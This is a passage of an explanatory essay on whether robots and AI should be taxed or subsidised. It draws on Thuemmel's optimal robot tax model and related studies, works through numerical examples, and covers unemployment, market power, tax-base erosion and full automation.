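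The CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, has a more direct connection to Thuemmel's work. According to the IT magazine Computable, the CPB analysed a robot tax and warned that officials would struggle to tell labour-saving machines from others and that firms might invest abroad instead. The CPB also found that automation widens inequality if routine workers are at the bottom of the wage scale, whereas in the Netherlands they mostly earn middle incomes. Thuemmel's argument also depends on where routine workers fall on the wage scale, and in his 2018 paper he thanks seminar participants at the CPB for their comments. The bureau's economists may well have known his work, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they relied on it.

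Newer work on taxing AI may be drawing more on Costinot and Werning. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) cites Costinot and Werning's study but not Thuemmel's, according to IDEAS, whose reference lists can be incomplete. IDEAS also lists Thuemmel's 2018 paper on the same page under "most related items", which means only that the two papers share sources, not that one cites the other. At least two 2026 studies of the economics of AI, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cite Bastani and Waldenström. A reader who followed these studies' references back would find the case for a small robot tax, but perhaps not Thuemmel's estimate of how little it would gain.

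### Three easy misreadings

Thuemmel advises against a robot tax because it gains so little, not because he found the best rate to be zero. A headline such as "Taxing robots? Not recommended" could suggest otherwise, but neither Nakatani nor the Dutch outlets attribute a zero rate to him. Readers could easily get that impression from Nakatani and Miyamoto's paper, since its introduction gives their own result of zero and then lists his article among related work.

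In Thuemmel's 2018 working paper, the best tax declines as robots get cheaper, but in his 2023 article, cheaper robots turn the best policy from a subsidy into a tax. Another possible mistake is to cite the old result as his current one. Nakatani avoids it because he read the later version. But the working paper is free to download and the article is not, so the old result is likely to keep circulating. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax falls as robots get cheaper, so readers may assume that Thuemmel's article shows the same pattern.

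The word "negligible" can also mislead. Thuemmel uses it for the gain from taxing robots, but readers may apply it to the effect of robots on inequality. Nextens and both university announcements report his meaning correctly. The confusion would be understandable, because he also thinks that robots have had modest effects so far. In the Barcelona report he cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers lowers wages by 0.37% and the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. The number of robots per thousand workers rose from about 0.36 to 1.65 between 1993 and 2016, which would imply that wages fell by about 0.5% and the share of people in work by about a quarter of a percentage point. Thuemmel calls this overall effect "rather small", notes that some places suffered much more, and describes the rise in wage inequality as moderate. In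 his 2018 simulations, the gain from the tax fades even as inequality grows, so a negligible gain is not evidence that automation is harmless.

### The reception of Costinot and Werning

Costinot and Werning reached a similar result, which MIT's news office publicized in 2022. The trade site EEDesignIt reported their estimate that a robot tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, given current American income taxes. That range includes both figures that Thuemmel had attributed to them. They also estimated that taxes on trade should be far lower, at 0.03% to 0.11%.

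Werning concluded that supporters of robot taxes had the direction right but the size wrong. Thuemmel's 2018 results support the same conclusion, since his 1.8% lies within Costinot and Werning's range of 1% to 3.7% and his 0.86% is just below it. But coverage of Costinot and Werning emphasised how high the tax should be, which sounds like a modest endorsement, while coverage of Thuemmel emphasised how much the tax would achieve, and $20 a year sounds like a rejection. Governments need both numbers, because a tax can have a best rate above zero and still not be worth collecting.

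EEDesignIt introduced the study with Gates's idea that a robot tax could make up for lost payroll taxes. But Costinot and Werning derived their rates from robots' effect on wage inequality, so their range of 1% to 3.7% can't be used to estimate the rate needed to replace that revenue.

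## Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

Thuemmel's reasoning carries over to AI because the formula in his 2018 working paper applies to any input that firms buy and that changes some wages relative to others. His estimates of 1.8% and $21 don't carry over, because they come from the effects of industrial robots, and the robot industry's definition of those (reprogrammable manipulators with at least three axes of movement) excludes software.

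To apply the formula to AI, a government would need to know how AI changes the pay of cognitive workers and manual workers, each relative to routine workers. Depending on the answers, the same reasoning can support either a tax on AI or a subsidy.

### Why the logic can favour a subsidy

In a 2019 interview with De Ingenieur, Thuemmel said that AI could make incomes more equal because it also affects jobs held by highly educated people. Anyone who wants to tax robots, he said, "would also need to subsidise AI" to be consistent.

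The earlier worked example shows why. There, 1% more robots raises the cognitive wage by 0.17% relative to the routine wage. Suppose that 1% more AI instead lowers it by 0.17%, that manual and routine wages stay in the same proportion, and that all the other figures are the same. The elasticities are then −0.17 and zero, and the right-hand side of the formula becomes:

−0.17 × 0.3 × 0.2 × (1/1.5)^4.33 − 0 ≈ −0.0018

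If the AI that firms use is worth 0.03, like the robots in the example, the best policy is a subsidy of about 6%. The subsidy works through the income tax, as the robot tax did. If AI lowers the engineer's wage from $50 an hour to $40, the engineer has to work five-eighths of the clerk's hours, instead of half, to earn as much as the clerk does at $25 an hour. Working less is then less attractive to the engineer, so the government can redistribute more.

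Thuemmel assumes that robots raise both cognitive and manual wages relative to routine wages. This assumption makes the elasticities positive, but the formula also works with negative ones, as long as cognitive workers still earn the most and manual workers the least.

The opposite result follows if AI mainly takes over routine office work, such as processing invoices, and makes experts more productive. With an elasticity of +0.17 at the top and zero at the bottom, the example gives a tax of about 6%. But the zero assumes that cleaners' pay falls along with clerks' pay, which it probably would not. If manual wages rise by 0.15% relative to routine wages, as they do with robots, the tax drops to 2%. If AI instead lowers analysts' pay more than clerks' pay and doesn't affect cleaners' pay, the elasticities could be −0.17 and +0.15. Both terms then favour a subsidy, which comes to almost 10%.

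The gain from such a policy could be larger than it was for robots. If the value of the machines and firms' response to prices stay the same, the gain rises roughly with the square of the wage effects. If AI moved relative wages twice as strongly as robots, the best rate would double and the gain would rise from Thuemmel's $21 per person per year to about $85. If AI moved them five times as strongly, the gain would be over $500.

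### What the evidence on wages can settle

The tax studies offer only limited evidence on which of these cases is closest to reality. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* states that earlier automation widened the wage gap between routine and non-routine workers and that AI seems to be narrowing it. Its source for AI is a 2025 study of European regions by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini. That study is mainly about labour's share of income, which can fall without any change in the gaps between workers. Prettner also co-wrote the tax paper, so the two are not independent.

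Other researchers measure how exposed different jobs are to AI. Nordström Skans and colleagues (2026) found that AI has less potential to raise efficiency in Sweden's welfare sector than in the rest of its economy, although the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, but caution that exposure measures capture what is technically possible rather than what firms do.

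Exposure to AI is also a poor guide to whether AI should be taxed or subsidised. A lawyer and a clerk could be equally exposed, with AI making the lawyer more productive and the clerk redundant. For robots, Thuemmel could use estimates of how each additional robot changed pay at every tenth of the wage scale. Similar estimates for AI would be a much better guide than exposure.

### When a subsidy turns into a tax

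In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka model what happens as AI gets better at cognitive work. Workers in their economy are either cognitive or manual and can't change type. There are two kinds of capital. Traditional capital, such as machines and buildings, raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, while AI lowers it. The government values everyone equally and can't tax people according to their type.

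As long as cognitive workers are the ones tempted to cut their hours to earn the same as manual workers, the best policy is to tax traditional capital and subsidise AI. This result formally proves Thuemmel's remark.

The policy reverses if manual workers become the group that could gain by matching the other's income. Suppose a plumber earns $50 an hour and AI has pushed an analyst's wage down to $25. The government now wants to support the analyst, but the plumber can qualify for the same support by working half the analyst's hours. A tax on AI raises the analyst's wage relative to the plumber's, which makes working less to qualify less tempting. The best policy is then to tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work.

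Growiec and his co-authors interpret this threshold as the point where cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, although nobody in their model can change jobs. They think AI could soon reach the threshold, but they don't estimate a date, tax rate or welfare gain. In Thuemmel's 1993 American data, cognitive workers earned more than twice as much as manual workers on average, so their relative pay would have to fall by more than half before the averages met. Individual workers would reach that point much sooner, because the wage ranges overlap.

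A universal basic income would not change the paper's results, because everyone would receive it whatever they earned. The paper also leaves out routine workers, which is a more serious limitation. In Thuemmel's model, the choice between a tax and a subsidy depends on how policy affects this middle group, which does many of the office jobs that AI might take over.

### A model with robots and AI together

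Nakatani and Miyamoto study a related question quantitatively, but they treat robots and AI as one kind of automation capital that replaces unskilled workers and complements skilled ones. AI in their model therefore works like Thuemmel's robots, and their result can't show what to do about AI that replaces experts.

When they raise the productivity of automation capital by 50%, the robot tax that maximises welfare once the economy has adjusted is zero. The best rate rises to only 0.2% if productivity grows by 150%, and to 1% if it grows by 200%. They attribute no result to Thuemmel when listing related studies, but later report that his 2023 article also found a best rate of at most 1%.

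The best tax rate depends much more on how easily automation can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. The baseline value is 1.9. The best robot tax approaches 10% when the elasticity is 20, far above the 2 to 3 that Nakatani and Miyamoto cite from a study of robots in Japan. But AI that could do a whole job unaided might have a much higher elasticity than a factory robot, so the extreme case is worth taking seriously.

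The result of zero stayed the same when Nakatani and Miyamoto revised much of the paper's other advice. In the April 2026 version, they recommended cutting the consumption tax in the baseline case. In July, they found that raising it to 66.8% would be best, though they warn against taking that rate literally.

### Where AI may break the assumptions

#### The income tax and jobs

If a government can't design its income tax as well as Thuemmel's 2018 model assumes, it gains more from changing the price of AI through a tax or subsidy. If AI narrows wage gaps, a weaker income tax strengthens the case for subsidising AI rather than taxing it.

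Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, also treat an automation tax as a second choice. They estimate that moving to the best taxes on labour and capital would raise American employment by 4.02% and bring automation to the right level. An extra automation tax becomes useful if that reform is impossible.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines another option: taxing the workers whom AI helps and supporting those it replaces. The necessary tax rate changes as AI becomes more productive, and in some cases keeps rising throughout the transition. The government would have to tax people according to how AI affects their work, much like the taxes by occupation that Thuemmel rules out.

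Unemployment, which Thuemmel's model leaves out, is a clearer reason for a tax. One of its costs, studied in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), is that workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other firms too. Suppose ten identical firms share a market and automating a task destroys $10 of demand. The firm that automates loses $1 and its rivals lose $9, so it automates too much. A tax of $9 per task would make it bear the full cost. This argument doesn't depend on wage gaps, so it could justify taxing AI even when Thuemmel's formula favours a subsidy. The size of the tax depends on how much spending is lost after benefits and new jobs replace some of it.

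#### Profits and ownership

Thuemmel assumes that firms compete until they make no profit and that robots sell for what they cost to produce. AI suppliers with market power could charge more than cost. If an AI service costs $100 to provide and sells for $120, buyers already face a 20% mark-up, much larger than a 1.8% tax, and they use less AI than they would at cost. Taxing its use would make this worse. Taxing the suppliers' profits may still make sense, since a well-designed profits tax raises money without changing which inputs firms buy.

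Thuemmel's model also has no shareholders. People gain or lose only through their wages and the tax system, so the model leaves out the inequality that arises if AI mainly enriches its owners. Including owners strengthens the case for taxing income from capital, but not necessarily for taxing AI in particular. In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, capitalists make up 1% of the population, own all the machines and receive the profits. They still find that it is best not to tax robots and to tax capital income at 3.6%, though the capital income tax raises welfare by only 0.01%.

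#### A shrinking labour tax base

A shift of income from workers to owners also affects government revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (January 2026), Korinek and Lockwood warned that AI could reduce revenue from taxes on labour just when the need for redistribution is greatest. In Thuemmel's model, the government can always raise more through the income tax, but that becomes harder as wages make up less of the economy.

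If labour is taxed at 40% and capital at 20% (illustrative rates), the government loses revenue worth 0.2% of national income for every percentage point of that income that moves from labour to capital. Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect for the European Union. In their main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20%. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output if public services keep up with demand. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points.

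Guerreiro and colleagues reject Gates's revenue argument because automation raises total tax receipts in their model. Receipts also rise in the European model, but more slowly than the economy, so both papers can be right. Automation's effect on receipts may also change over time. Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos (2023) concluded in *Automation and Taxation* that it depends on the technology and how far it has spread.

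None of this requires a tax on AI itself. In the European model, the shortfall arises because capital of every kind bears less tax than labour. In a summary of their work, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood argue that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour. They also distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. A tax on every AI token would fall on both, but the production-efficiency principle allows taxes only on what people consume, not on what firms use in production.

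#### Borders and definitions

Thuemmel models a closed economy, which leaves out firms that avoid a robot tax by moving production abroad. A tax on AI could be even easier to avoid, because a firm can use a model that runs in another country. Firms could easily avoid a tax on data centres this way, but a tax on their purchases of AI would be harder to avoid unless they moved abroad too.

By contrast, when AI profits go to foreign owners, the home country may collect no tax on the profits or on what the owners spend. Bastani and colleagues find that budgets can then worsen even if public services don't grow. This gives a country a reason to tax AI income at its source, though investors may leave in response.

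Any special rate for AI also needs a definition of AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who doubt that governments could define, administer or justify even a robot tax. A tax on AI would be harder still, since AI comes inside ordinary software and the same program can replace one employee while helping another. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests that purchasing records may help governments see how much firms automate, but these records don't show how AI affected anyone's job.

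For robots, this problem may not matter much, because Thuemmel found in 2023 that taxing them differently from other equipment brings almost no gain. Taxing AI differently could matter much more. If AI narrows wage gaps while other machines widen them, AI calls for a subsidy and the other machines for a tax, so a single rate would be wrong for at least one of them.

### If AI does all the work

Thuemmel's argument applies only if people work, because a robot tax helps only by changing wages. Guerreiro and colleagues show what happens when this condition fails. In their simplest model, robots and routine workers do the same tasks equally well, so a routine worker can earn no more than the after-tax cost of a robot. If a robot does an hour of work for $10, a 5% tax lets the worker earn at most $10.50. If the robot's cost falls to $1, the maximum falls to $1.05.

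Once robots do all the routine work, the best robot tax in this model is zero, because there are no routine wages left to raise and the tax only makes production less efficient. In their more detailed model, the best rate is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It then falls to zero because the workers who chose their occupations before the policy began have retired, not because automation is complete.

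The tax in Thuemmel's 2018 model never quite reaches zero, because cognitive and manual workers remain after routine work disappears. But at the start of his simulations, 1% more robots widens the gap between cognitive and manual pay by only about 0.02%, so taxing robots would do little to narrow it. AI could affect these two groups much more unequally. If it lowered cognitive pay without changing manual pay, the remaining policy would be a subsidy, possibly a large one.

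If AI did the work of all three groups, there would be no wages left to compress. Thuemmel's reason for taxing or subsidising AI would then disappear, even if a few people owned all of it and everyone else depended on transfers. Korinek and Lockwood consider a more extreme future, in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing stock, because taking more now leaves less to grow for later. The best tax rate then depends on how much people value the present over the future.
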